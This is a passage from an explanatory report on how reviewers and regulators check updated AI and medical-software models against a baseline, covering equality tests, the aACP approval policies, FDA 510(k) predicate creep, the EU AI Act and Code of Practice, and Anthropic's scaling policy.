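If the provider runs the original on its own computers, the reviewer has to confirm that the model is the original. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest secure hardware that signs each response together with a record of the weights and configuration that produced it. This requires the provider's cooperation and equipment that AI companies do not yet use at scale. Without that cooperation, the reviewer has to judge from the responses whether the model is the original.

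*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, to a trusted copy of the model and to the interface under test. The tester assumes that the two produce responses with the same probabilities, then checks whether the responses give evidence against this. The trusted sample can also come from the same interface at an earlier date, to test whether the model has changed since then.

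Single responses vary too much to compare one by one, so the test compares groups. It measures the similarity of two responses to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token or character. If S₁ is the average similarity between two responses from the trusted copy, S₂ that between two responses from the interface, and S₁₂ that between one response from each, the test calculates

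MMD = S₁ + S₂ − 2 × S₁₂

The expected value of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero if both sources serve the same model. To find out how large a value could arise by chance, the tester repeats the calculation many times with two samples from the trusted copy. MMD as defined here is a squared distance, so only its square root obeys the triangle inequality, although Gao and colleagues write that MMD itself does. After a series of small updates in one direction, the MMD between the first and last models can therefore be much larger than the sum of the MMDs for each update, as with KL.

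In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten responses to each, the test detected models that had been quantized or watermarked (made to produce text with a hidden statistical pattern) with a median power of 77.4%. It detected the mildest quantization much less often. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

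Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each interface with Meta's published weights at full and half precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the flagged interfaces were as far from Meta's weights as a different model would have been.

Later researchers have tried to make such tests harder to evade and less sensitive to harmless differences. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one response per prompt from the interface and about 100 from a copy of the model that the tester runs locally. If the models are the same, the ranks of the interface's tokens among the local model's probabilities should be evenly spread. The tester must therefore be able to run the original and read its token probabilities. *AgentProv*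 (2026) applies an MMD test to an agent's choice of tools, which small changes to the prompt rarely affect. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that an honest provider may run a model in many legitimate ways, so a test against a single reference can raise false alarms. Allowing for all of them reduces false alarms but can make real substitutions harder to detect.

An equality test is useful for confirming that the preserved original is genuine, or that nobody has changed the current version between approved updates. It can't be used to decide whether to accept an update. A developer trains an update to change some of the model's responses, so the presumption that the two versions are equal is false, and a powerful enough test will reject it. Usama and Qadir write that equality testing "rejects every useful update". A rejection also doesn't show whether the responses improved.

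An equality test also misplaces the burden of proof for approving updates. A candidate passes unless the data reveal a difference, so a small sample makes passing easier, whereas in a non-inferiority test it makes passing harder because the data must rule out an unacceptable loss. A reviewer could instead set a tolerance on the MMD, but it would be hard to choose one that means much to users. When Gao and colleagues compared providers on programming problems, differences in MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

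### Gains made since certification

The main objection to a fixed reference, raised by supporters of the incremental baseline, is that a model whose refusal rate has improved from 90% to 98% could fall back to 91% and still pass. The permitted fall is the tolerance plus everything gained since certification, so it grows as the model improves. Feng and colleagues think a fixed reference can be useful when the original is already highly accurate, but it did badly in one of their simulations, in which proposals alternately worsened and improved.

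A supporter can reply that the auditor never certified a 98% refusal rate. If the certified model refused 90% of harmful requests, a version that refuses 91% still meets the certified standard. Users who have come to depend on the higher rate need protection too, but the reviewer can protect them by adding a second check against the incumbent. With a tolerance of 1 point on both checks, the comparison with the incumbent would block a sudden fall from 98% to 91%. A model that declined by less than a point per update could keep passing that check, but the comparison with the original would stop it from falling below 89%.

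## The case for combining baselines

Checking each candidate against both the incumbent and the certified original stops sudden drops, but small losses can still add up and erase the improvements made since certification. Supporters of combined baselines also want to prevent this, which a reviewer can do by adding a minimum score, comparing each candidate with every earlier version, moving the reference only after an improvement, or scheduling regular full audits.

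### A minimum score alongside the incumbent

Google's *Production ML systems*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes sudden degradation from slow degradation. A bug can make a new version much worse than the previous one, and comparing the two will show it. That comparison may miss a slow decline over several versions, so the guide also recommends checking that the model meets a fixed threshold on a validation set (examples kept out of training). *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) had already recommended tight limits for the comparison with the previous version and looser ones for slow decline. This advice came from experience with Google's own systems, and the paper did not measure how much decline it prevents.

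Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and an update passes the audit only if the new version refuses at least 95% and scores no more than 1 point below the incumbent. If each update loses 0.8 points, the first three pass and bring the rate down to 95.6%. The fourth would pass the comparison with the incumbent, but it fails the minimum because the rate would be 94.8%. The minimum limits the total loss to 3 points, however many updates follow. The comparison with the incumbent is still useful because it would catch a faulty version that fell from 98% to 95.5% in one update, which the minimum alone would allow.

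An overall score can hide a sharp decline for one group of users. Breck and colleagues give the example of a model whose accuracy rises by 1% overall but falls by 50% for one country. They suggest setting both limits for each important group, such as an error rate that stays below 5% and rises by less than 1 point from the last release. Under those limits, a group's error rate could rise by 0.9 points per update, from 1% to 4.6% in four updates, before a fifth such rise failed the audit. Checking more groups also raises the chance of a false verdict. To limit this, *Pay Only for Disagreement* divides the permitted chance of error equally among the groups, so with 20 groups and a total of 5%, each group gets 0.25%.

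### What an absolute standard permits

A reviewer can apply a minimum score without a reference model, so nobody has to keep the original running or prove that it is genuine. A minimum score can also block a candidate that is no worse than an already poor predecessor. If the reviewer sets the minimum one tolerance below the original's score and never changes the test, the minimum limits the total loss as a fixed reference does.

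A fixed threshold and a comparison with the original model can give different results when the test changes. Google advises engineers to update the validation set when it no longer resembles live data, but to keep the same threshold. Suppose the model has lost 2 points since certification, but the new examples are easier and raise every model's score by 2 points. The model's score stays the same, so the reviewer sees no decline. Running the original model on the new examples would reveal the loss.

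An absolute standard also permits any decline that stays above the threshold. If the threshold is a 90% refusal rate and the certified model refused 98% of harmful requests, an updated model can answer 10% of them instead of 2% and still pass. This may satisfy a regulator who has good evidence that 90% is safe, but it is unlikely to satisfy a customer who chose the model because it refused 98%.

Some harms have no threshold because nobody thought to set one. A model might start giving reckless financial advice while its refusal rate stays the same, so comparing its refusal rate with the original model's would also miss the change. Model diffing might detect it, but that requires a reference model.

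### Comparing with every approved version

Feng and colleagues propose a policy in which the reviewer compares each candidate with every version approved so far, from the original to the incumbent. They call it aACP-BAC, for "automatic algorithmic change protocol" and "bad approval count". An approval counts as bad if, compared with at least one previously approved version, the new version is more than ε worse on some measure or better on none.

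If every verdict is right, each score stays within ε of the highest score that any approved version has reached. With a tolerance of 1 point, a model that has risen from 90% to 98% can't fall below 97%. The policy also blocks some harmless updates, such as a quantized model that matches the incumbent and costs less to run but isn't better on any measure of quality. If the reviewer counted running cost as a measure, the developer could give up some quality to save money, but no quality score could fall more than ε below the best approved version's.

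The reviewer tests the candidate against the oldest approved version first, then works forward and stops at the first failure. This order controls the error rate without dividing the permitted chance of error among the tests. Suppose the candidate is truly unacceptable compared with three earlier versions. To be approved, it must pass the test against the oldest of the three. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a candidate, the chance of a bad approval is at most 5%, and the remaining tests can only lower that chance.

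A candidate that does not pass at once can wait for more data. The reviewer repeats the tests as new results arrive, up to a maximum waiting time, and sets the pass marks so that the chance of error across all the repeats stays within the permitted limit. If another version is approved in the meantime, the candidate must also pass a test against that version.

Each candidate's permitted chance of error comes out of a limited budget. In their simulations, Feng and colleagues set this budget at 20% over a window of 15 time steps, which limits the expected number of bad approvals in the window to 0.2. The developer uses part of the budget when the tests on a candidate begin and gets it back when those tests drop out of the window. A developer who proposes a new version at every step and divides the budget evenly can allow each version only about a 1.3% chance of error, so a candidate needs stronger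 evidence to pass than it would in a single test at 5%.

### Benchmarks and the error budget

A developer whose model keeps improving may find this budget too strict. Feng and colleagues designed a second policy, aACP-BABR (BABR stands for "bad approval and benchmark ratios"), for cases where the model should improve on average and an occasional drop is tolerable. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved at least as good as the previous benchmark on every measure and better on at least one. The original model is the first benchmark.

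The reviewer approves candidates with the same tests as before, but the limit on bad approvals now depends on progress:

E[bad approvals] / E[1 + new benchmarks] ≤ α

E is the expected number within the window, and α is the limit, again 20% in the simulations. Without new benchmarks, the budget is the same as under aACP-BAC. Each new benchmark adds another 20%, so four of them would raise the budget to one expected bad approval. A similar rule, with its own budget, limits the number of versions that become benchmarks without being superior. The budget for approvals must also hold over every shorter window, so a developer cannot save the allowance from an old benchmark for a later burst of weak proposals.

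The following example applies both policies to four proposals. The model is a medical test whose original version has a sensitivity of 80% (the share of ill patients it detects) and a specificity of 80% (the share of healthy patients it clears). The tolerance is 2 percentage points for each measure. Each candidate's tests use 5% of the budget, and the reviewer reaches the right verdict before the next proposal arrives.

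| Proposal | Sensitivity | Specificity | Verdict under both policies | Budget left, aACP-BAC | Budget left, aACP-BABR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 78.5% | Approved | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 79% | Fails against the original | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 83% | 81% | Approved, becomes a benchmark | 5% | 25% |
| 4 | 82% | 78.5% | Fails against proposal 3 | 0% | 20% |

Compared with the original, proposal 1 gains a point of sensitivity and loses 1.5 points of specificity, so it is acceptable but not a benchmark. A reviewer who compared proposal 2 only with the incumbent, proposal 1, would approve it too, because it gains half a point of specificity and loses 1.5 points of sensitivity. But proposal 2 is worse than the original on both measures. Proposal 3 beats the original and proposal 1 on both.

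Proposal 4 would pass a check against the original alone, since it gains 2 points of sensitivity and loses 1.5 of specificity. It fails because it is worse than proposal 3 on both measures, by 2.5 points on specificity. aACP-BAC now requires the developer to wait until the tests on proposal 1 leave the window, while aACP-BABR allows more tests because of the new benchmark.

Feng and colleagues tie the budget to benchmarks because a developer can easily inflate the number of approvals. Suppose model A has a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 79.5%, and model B has a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 80.5%. Each is a point worse on one measure and a point better on the other, so each is an acceptable replacement for the other. A developer could propose A, then B, then A again, and get an approval each time. If approvals added to the budget, these swaps would allow more tests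 of truly bad candidates. Neither model can become a benchmark by replacing the other, since neither is at least as good on both measures.

A reviewer who compares candidates with every earlier version would catch an exact copy of A, because it is no better than the first A on any measure. The developer can get around this by slightly changing the score at which the test reports a patient as ill. Each change trades a little sensitivity for specificity or the reverse, so every version is better than each earlier one on one of the two measures. Approvals can continue, but the developer still earns no benchmarks.

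### Moving the reference only after an improvement

In aACP-BABR, benchmarks affect only the error budget, and candidates still have to pass against every approved version. A reviewer could also use benchmarks for rebasing, replacing the fixed reference with a later version only after that version has proved superior. The reference can then only improve. Since every candidate must come within ε of it, the current version also stays within ε of the certified original, provided that the verdicts are right. If the reference moves from 90% to 98%, the lowest permitted rate rises from 89% to 97%. The reviewer only has to keep the reference and the incumbent running, while aACP-BAC requires every approved version.

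The reviewer must rebase only on a version that tests as superior to the current reference. If passing a non-inferiority test is enough, each new reference can be slightly worse than the last, as with an incremental baseline, though less often. Even a superiority test can wrongly pass a worse version, so the reviewer should run it on new data, because the results that made the version look promising may be partly luck.

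Small improvements are hard to prove. A reviewer who tests the two versions on separate samples needs nearly 60,000 cases for each to have an 80% chance of confirming a rise from 98% to 98.2% at the 5% level. Confirming a rise from 96% to 98% takes only about 900 per version. Gains of 0.2 points may therefore go unprotected for a while, but they accumulate against the unchanged reference until the reviewer can detect the total.

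A model judged on many measures may never qualify for a new reference. If each of ten measures were equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others, an update would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of improving all ten. The reviewer could keep a separate reference for each measure, but would then have to run up to ten old versions.

Breck and colleagues describe how careless rebasing happens in ordinary software work. A golden test partly trains a model and compares the result with an earlier one stored in a "golden file". Such tests break often and reveal little about the cause, so engineers are tempted to keep "blindly updating the golden file". The reference then changes because a new version failed to match it.

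### Full audits between automatic approvals

Under aACP-BAC, the developer gets error budget back because the window is finite, but errors older than the window still affect the model. A limit of 0.2 expected bad approvals per 15 steps allows about two in 150 steps. Limiting bad approvals over the model's whole life would require an infinite window, and the developer would never get any budget back. The reviewer would have to save some budget for every later candidate, so the permitted chance of error for each one would shrink towards zero, along with the chance that a good candidate passes. Statisticians call this "alpha-death", after the symbol for the error budget.

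Balachandran's schedule for an unlimited series of audits, in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, seems to avoid this problem only if the reviewer can keep collecting labels until the evidence is sufficient. In that case, even the hundredth audit needs only three to four times as many labels as the first. Feng and colleagues instead assume a limited amount of data at each step and a maximum waiting time. With the same amount of data, if an audit at the error level of Balachandran's first had an 80% chance of approving a given good update, an audit at the error level of the hundredth would have only about a 4% chance.

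Feng and colleagues conclude that neither of their policies can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. They suggest that experts do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and that the manufacturer use an automatic policy in between. The automatic policy then only has to control errors until the next analysis, and the experts can look for problems that the policy's fixed measures do not cover.

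Regular audits also catch changes that never went through approval. Facchini cites a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that found large differences in how each model handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions over that period, although OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it had updated them. Facchini distinguishes version drift, where the provider keeps the same model under a name but changes how it delivers it, from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model. A reviewer who tests only announced updates can miss both.

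Usama and Qadir provide a way to decide how often to audit. Their certificates set an upper limit on each update's leakage, the share of inputs outside the update's declared scope on which the model's decision changes. These limits add up across updates. To be sure that no more than 10% of decisions outside all the declared scopes have changed, a reviewer would need a full audit after two updates with limits of 5% each, or after five with limits of 2% each. The true total may be lower, so the reviewer could first compare the current version directly with the last audited one and postpone the audit if little has changed.

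China's medical regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), uses a combination of this kind. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a manufacturer that retrains a model on new data compares its performance with that of the last registered version. If the difference is statistically significant, the manufacturer must submit the change for review. Otherwise, it can handle the change through its own quality system. Because the registered version stays the reference across unregistered retrainings, small losses can add up to a significant difference and trigger a review. But the rule misplaces the burden of proof, as an equality test does, because a change avoids review unless a significant difference is found.

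Every new registration also changes the reference version. If experts compare the current version only with the one they last reviewed, performance can decline from one full audit to the next as it can from one update to the next, but more slowly. They can prevent this by also comparing the current version with the first certified one, or by requiring the same minimum score at every audit.

### Approval when the population changes

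Both aACP policies assume that the people who use the model, and the data that describe them, stay much the same. If they change, the ranking of the model's versions may change too. Feng and colleagues find it hard to define a bad approval under those conditions, because an update that looks bad one month may look very good the next. They recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before using either policy.

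The certified original can also become a poor standard without any change to its weights. Feng trained a model on Yelp reviews from January 2008 to predict the number of stars from the text, then left it unchanged. Over the following decade, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. A candidate with an error of 1.15 stars on the latest reviews would have shown no loss when checked against the original.

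Feng's method for such conditions, learning-to-approve (L2A), selects versions by their recent performance. The system can abstain from predicting, for example by referring a patient to a doctor, at a fixed penalty. At each step, the reviewer collects new cases with known outcomes and estimates the loss of every version proposed so far. Any version whose loss might exceed the abstention penalty by more than a set margin gets no weight. The system's prediction is a weighted average of the rest, so an older version can stay in use as long as it performs well.

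The best way to set these weights depends on how fast the population is changing. If it is stable, a long record is informative and the reviewer can approve good updates quickly. If it changes often, the reviewer should rely on recent results and abstain more. L2A therefore runs several approval strategies side by side, including one that always abstains, and updates the weight of each strategy after every step:

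new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−λ × loss)

The learning rate λ determines how quickly the weights respond, and it averaged 1.6 in Feng's simulations. At that rate, after ten steps, a strategy with a loss of 0.3 per step has 4% of the weight of a strategy with a loss of 0.1 per step.

Feng proves that the average loss over the whole period will not exceed the loss from abstaining plus a margin ε, whatever versions the developer proposes. The proof requires representative data with correct outcomes at every step and a limit on how fast the population can change. This guarantee is absolute, whereas earlier methods of this type guaranteed only that the system would do nearly as well as the best sequence of available versions, and those versions might all be poor.

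The margin can be large. In the simulations, Feng set it at 60% of the loss assigned to abstaining, so if that loss is 0.10, the average loss could reach 0.16. The guarantee covers only the average, so good months can offset a bad one without helping the patients treated in it. Averaging works for numerical predictions, such as a patient's risk of death, but a provider can't average written answers from several versions in the same way.

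## Which baseline regulators and AI developers use

Regulators often compare an updated product with the last version that passed a formal assessment, and rarely with only the version just before it. The baseline then stays the same through small updates until a new assessment. China's medical regulator and the FDA both take this approach. The European Union's AI Act measures changes to high-risk systems from their first assessment, and a voluntary EU code for the most advanced models combines several baselines. AI companies leave more to their own judgement, and some don't name a baseline.

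The table shows the baseline each regime compares a change with, whether it adds changes together, and what requires the developer to repeat the full assessment. In most of these regimes, the developer does that assessment itself.

| Regime | Baseline | Are changes added together? | What triggers a new full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, device software | Most recently cleared version | Yes | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of use |
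| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | First conformity assessment | Not stated | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose |
| EU Code of Practice | Last risk report, or a reference model | Not stated | Reason to doubt the last risk report, or six months for the most capable models |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | All models whose risks it has analysed in public | Not stated | Three to six months, or sooner for a much more capable model |
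| OpenAI (April 2025) | Not stated | Not stated | A new frontier model, or an unexpectedly large gain from an update |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Not stated | Not stated | A new frontier model, or a material gain in a later version |
| California | Existing frontier model | Only for computing power | A "substantially modified" version, which requires a public report |

### Software in medical devices

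Most medical devices that need FDA review reach the US market through a 510(k) submission. To get FDA clearance, the manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. If the manufacturer later changes the software, it decides for itself whether the change needs a new submission. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) is the FDA's guidance on that decision.

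The FDA requires a new submission for a major change in intended use or for any change that, in the words of the regulation quoted in its guidance, "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". A small test can help a manufacturer avoid review under the Chinese rule, but not in the same way under the American one, because "could" covers possible effects and a test that finds no loss doesn't show that a significant one is impossible.

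The FDA explains in slides on the guidance that the comparison is with the device "as most recently cleared", under a heading that also mentions the cumulative effect of changes. *Time for a Reboot* (2016), a note on the draft by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the same baseline. According to the Digital Medicine Society, an industry association, manufacturers must therefore evaluate changes cumulatively and submit the device again if the combined effect is large enough.

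Suppose the cleared version of a diagnostic program detects 90% of tumours, each update lowers this by 0.8 points, and the manufacturer treats a loss of 2 points as significant (an illustrative figure). The first two updates need no submission to the FDA. The third does, because it lowers detection to 87.6%, which is 2.4 points below the cleared version. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one, none of the updates would require a submission.

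The FDA also tells manufacturers to assess simultaneous changes both separately and together, since two changes that are harmless alone can cause harm in combination. For example, a new image filter might add faint spots that the old program would have ignored, but that the updated program reports as tumours because its alert threshold was also lowered.

RAPS's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on 510(k) Device Modifications* reports that, under the 2016 draft, a manufacturer most likely needs no new submission if it only returns a device to its most recently cleared specifications. This is because the baseline is the version the FDA last examined, which the restored device matches. With an incremental baseline, going back would count as another change, and a reviewer might block it if the newer version scored higher on some measure. Updates that only strengthen cybersecurity usually need no new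 submission either.

The baseline moves when the FDA clears a new version. In the example, if the agency accepts the version that detects 87.6% of tumours as substantially equivalent, the next updates are compared with that version. Three more updates of the same size would lower the rate to 85.2% before another submission was due. This rebasing doesn't require the new reference to be better than the old one. The FDA's review may stop the decline, but the comparison that triggers the review no longer includes the original version.

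### Changes agreed in advance

A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve future updates before making them. It submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can release updates that follow the plan without a new submission. Feng and colleagues examined this approach in 2019, when it was still a proposal, and it has since become part of US law.

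Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices, the manufacturer should compare the device with each planned change against the unchanged device, explain how the changes affect one another, and describe their combined effect. This assessment uses a fixed baseline, but the manufacturer makes it before the updates exist. Its value therefore depends on whether the tests and pass marks in the plan can show that the real updates turned out as described.

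The law also requires any manufacturer that uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, as it was before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, updates that the agency had never examined individually could become the standard for new products.

### Predicate creep

A cleared device can serve as the predicate for another, so the FDA may clear device B because it is similar to A, then C because it is similar to B. This can continue until the latest device has little in common with the first. Critics call this predicate creep. As in bio-creep, the comparator changes with each approval, but the losses can be harder to see. Researchers in a non-inferiority trial measure how patients fare on both treatments, while many 510(k) submissions rely on similarities in design and on laboratory tests, with no clinical trial.

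One well-documented case is the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant from DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its predicates, and their predicates in turn, through 95 devices and more than five decades, back to early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned. The FDA cleared the ASR XL without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after British registry data showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years.

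A full review of one device in the chain of predicates would not have solved the problem if the reviewer had asked only whether it resembled the device before it. In 2016 the FDA began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips, which meant manufacturers had to provide evidence that the device itself was safe and effective.

Devices cleared through a predicate also don't automatically lose their clearance when the predicate turns out to be faulty. A device that its maker has voluntarily withdrawn can still serve as a predicate, unless the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it unlawful. An error early in the chain can therefore affect later products even after it is discovered.

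### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to complete a conformity assessment before putting them on the market. The assessment checks the system against the law's requirements, including those on data, human oversight and accuracy. Providers can assess many of these systems themselves.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The baseline is therefore the initial assessment, including its record of planned changes, rather than the latest release.

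Neither article mentions accumulation. The definition refers to "a change", so a provider might assess each update by itself and find every one too small to matter. But compliance is an absolute standard, so it offers some protection, as any minimum score does. An update that takes the system below the required level affects compliance even if it is no larger than earlier updates.

This protection is weaker where the requirement is vague. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a number. Providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, so a regulator could hold later versions to the original figures. But the regulator would lose that reference if the provider revised the figures after each small loss of accuracy.

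If a system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification when the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the initial assessment. As with the FDA's plans, the exemption covers only declared changes, and showing that an update stayed within the declaration is a separate technical problem. The provider could declare the size of each step, the total change it expects, or both, but the law doesn't specify which to declare.

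These rules do not apply yet. Under an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems start on December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the AI Act, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws.

### The EU code for the most advanced models

General-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks, come under another part of the AI Act. The duties for new models began in August 2025, and enforcement followed a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code that independent experts drafted. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

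The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, applies to the most advanced models. Its chairs drafted it assuming that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. It covers "systemic" risks, which include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over a model.

In a full assessment, the provider identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable with a margin for error. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete the assessment before releasing the model and send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. When it repeats the assessment, it may reuse any parts of the earlier one that are still appropriate, so even a full assessment of an update may include much less new testing than the first.

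A provider must repeat the process when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The code's examples include a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, perhaps through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. A serious incident or a discovery that casts doubt on the earlier tests can also be a reason, so even an unchanged model may need a new assessment. If the provider has changed the model on purpose, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

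The code also requires the provider to state in its report the conditions under which its case would no longer hold, but leaves the choice of conditions to the provider. The provider could use them to limit cumulative drift, for instance by stating that the case fails if the refusal rate drops below 97% or a score for hacking ability rises above a certain level, whether in one update or over twenty.

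The code has no explicit rule for adding small changes together, but two of its provisions make a long series of unexamined updates less likely. One requires lighter tests at chosen points during the model's life, such as after a certain time or amount of training, and the results can lead to a full assessment. The other requires providers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A provider can skip updating a report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last one. The comparison is with the last report, not the last release, so ten small model updates since that report count as a change even if each was negligible.

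### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

A provider can avoid some of these duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider then doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of its report. The status applies to one risk at a time, so a model can qualify for the risk of cyberattacks but not for the risk of biological weapons. The provider can skip the six-monthly updates only if the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified.

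The model has to meet three conditions, all relative to the reference:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
- On simple benchmarks of general and risk-related ability, the model scores no higher, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

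The benchmark condition is the reverse of a non-inferiority test on quality, because the concern is that the new model might be more capable and therefore more dangerous. The provider must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model. Poor data should therefore make the status harder to get, as in a non-inferiority test.

Weakened safeguards get less attention than increased ability. If an update lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 98% to 90% but left every capability score unchanged, the model would still meet the benchmark condition. A provider that knew about the decline and could foresee a material increase in risk would have to deny the model the status, but the listed benchmarks wouldn't reveal the decline because they don't measure refusals.

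The reference model must normally have completed the full assessment and been found to have acceptable risks, and the AI Office must have received the report. The provider must also know enough about the model's design and safeguards, a condition the code treats as met for the provider's own models. A model does not qualify if there are other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

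Models released before the code's publication on July 10, 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment. The 510(k) system likewise accepted devices that were on sale before its rules began in 1976. The exception is less worrying for AI models, at least for capability, because a candidate can't score meaningfully higher than its reference. A model from early 2025 therefore can't serve as the reference for a much more capable one from late 2026.

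### Whether such comparisons can form a chain

Suppose model A has passed a full assessment and scores 60 on a test of hacking ability, and the provider treats a difference of 1 point as negligible. Model B scores 61, so it counts as similarly safe by comparison with A. If B can then serve as the reference for C, which scores 62, and each later model can be compared with the one before it, the tenth model after A could score 70 and still count as similarly safe. If every model has to be compared with A, C fails because it scores 2 points higher.

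The code does not expressly forbid the chain, but its requirement that the reference model be fully assessed should prevent it in most cases. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because it resembled A has not been fully assessed. The code also directs signatories to interpret its terms according to their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a chain of unexamined small increases would defeat that purpose.

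A provider could argue that a similarly safe model can itself become a reference model. Even a similarly safe model is assessed before release, and the provider sends the AI Office a report on it. If the provider may reuse earlier work and skip exempted steps, it might claim that the remaining steps are the full process for that model. The AI Office could settle this by requiring a reference model to have completed the assessment without relying on any exemption for similarity to another model.

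Unlike the 510(k) system, the code has a rule for references that turn out to be unsafe. If A loses its status, the provider has six months to find another suitable reference for B or to complete everything it skipped for B. But if the provider has already used B as the reference for C, the code doesn't specify what happens to C. A strict reviewer would doubt B because A failed, and would then question C's status too.

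### Anthropic's policy

The companies that develop the most advanced models also publish their own rules for assessing dangerous capabilities. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report, either from automated research or from acting against human intentions.

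Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. Those earlier analyses can be in a Risk Report, a system card (the document on testing and safety that accompanies a release) or elsewhere. The baseline is therefore the most capable model with a public analysis, however brief, which may not be the last model released or the last to receive a full assessment.

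This can let small gains add up between reports, because each public analysis of a more capable model raises the baseline. Suppose an increase of 10 points on a capability scale counts as significant, and Anthropic releases five models, each 4 points above the last. If every system card analyses the relevant risks, each new model is only 4 points above the most capable one already covered, so none needs a separate analysis. If the cards contain no such analysis, the baseline stays where it was, and the third release exceeds it by 12 points, enough to count as significant.

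The Risk Reports limit the problem because one is due within six months, regardless of the size of the updates. They also cover the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, not only the change since the last report. They resemble the regular expert reviews that Feng and colleagues suggested for medical software, but are much more frequent.

For public releases, only capability can trigger a separate analysis. A model that is no more capable than its predecessor but refuses fewer harmful requests would not need one. The next Risk Report should discuss the change, because it has to cover the model's behaviour and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The report must also describe noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous report, so the baseline for safeguards moves each time. Anthropic says it should make "a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing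 the risk.

Some of Anthropic's thresholds have a fixed baseline. One applies to models that could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new biological or chemical weapons. The policy's example of "otherwise" is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Each generation might add only a little help over the previous year's models, but a comparison with 2023 measures the total increase.

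A similar threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would consider it met if AI progress became twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate the company had seen without significant help from AI, and automation was a plausible cause. The comparison rate must come from at least three generations of models. A gradual acceleration therefore can't raise its own baseline, as long as Anthropic leaves out the years in which AI was already contributing.

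Anthropic itself decides whether a model is significantly more capable. It must involve an outside reviewer if two conditions hold: a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that meets the threshold for automated research, and the public version omits important information. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, calls the first condition "a very high bar". Anthropic must also arrange an outside review, public or private, whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

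The policy has also changed often, and version 3.4 was the fifth version since February 2026. Anthropic (2026) described the two changes to the policy's text in April's version 3.1 as clarifications that did not significantly alter its substance. The company records how each version differs from the one before, so readers have to compare the first and last versions to see the total change.

### How the triggers became less exact

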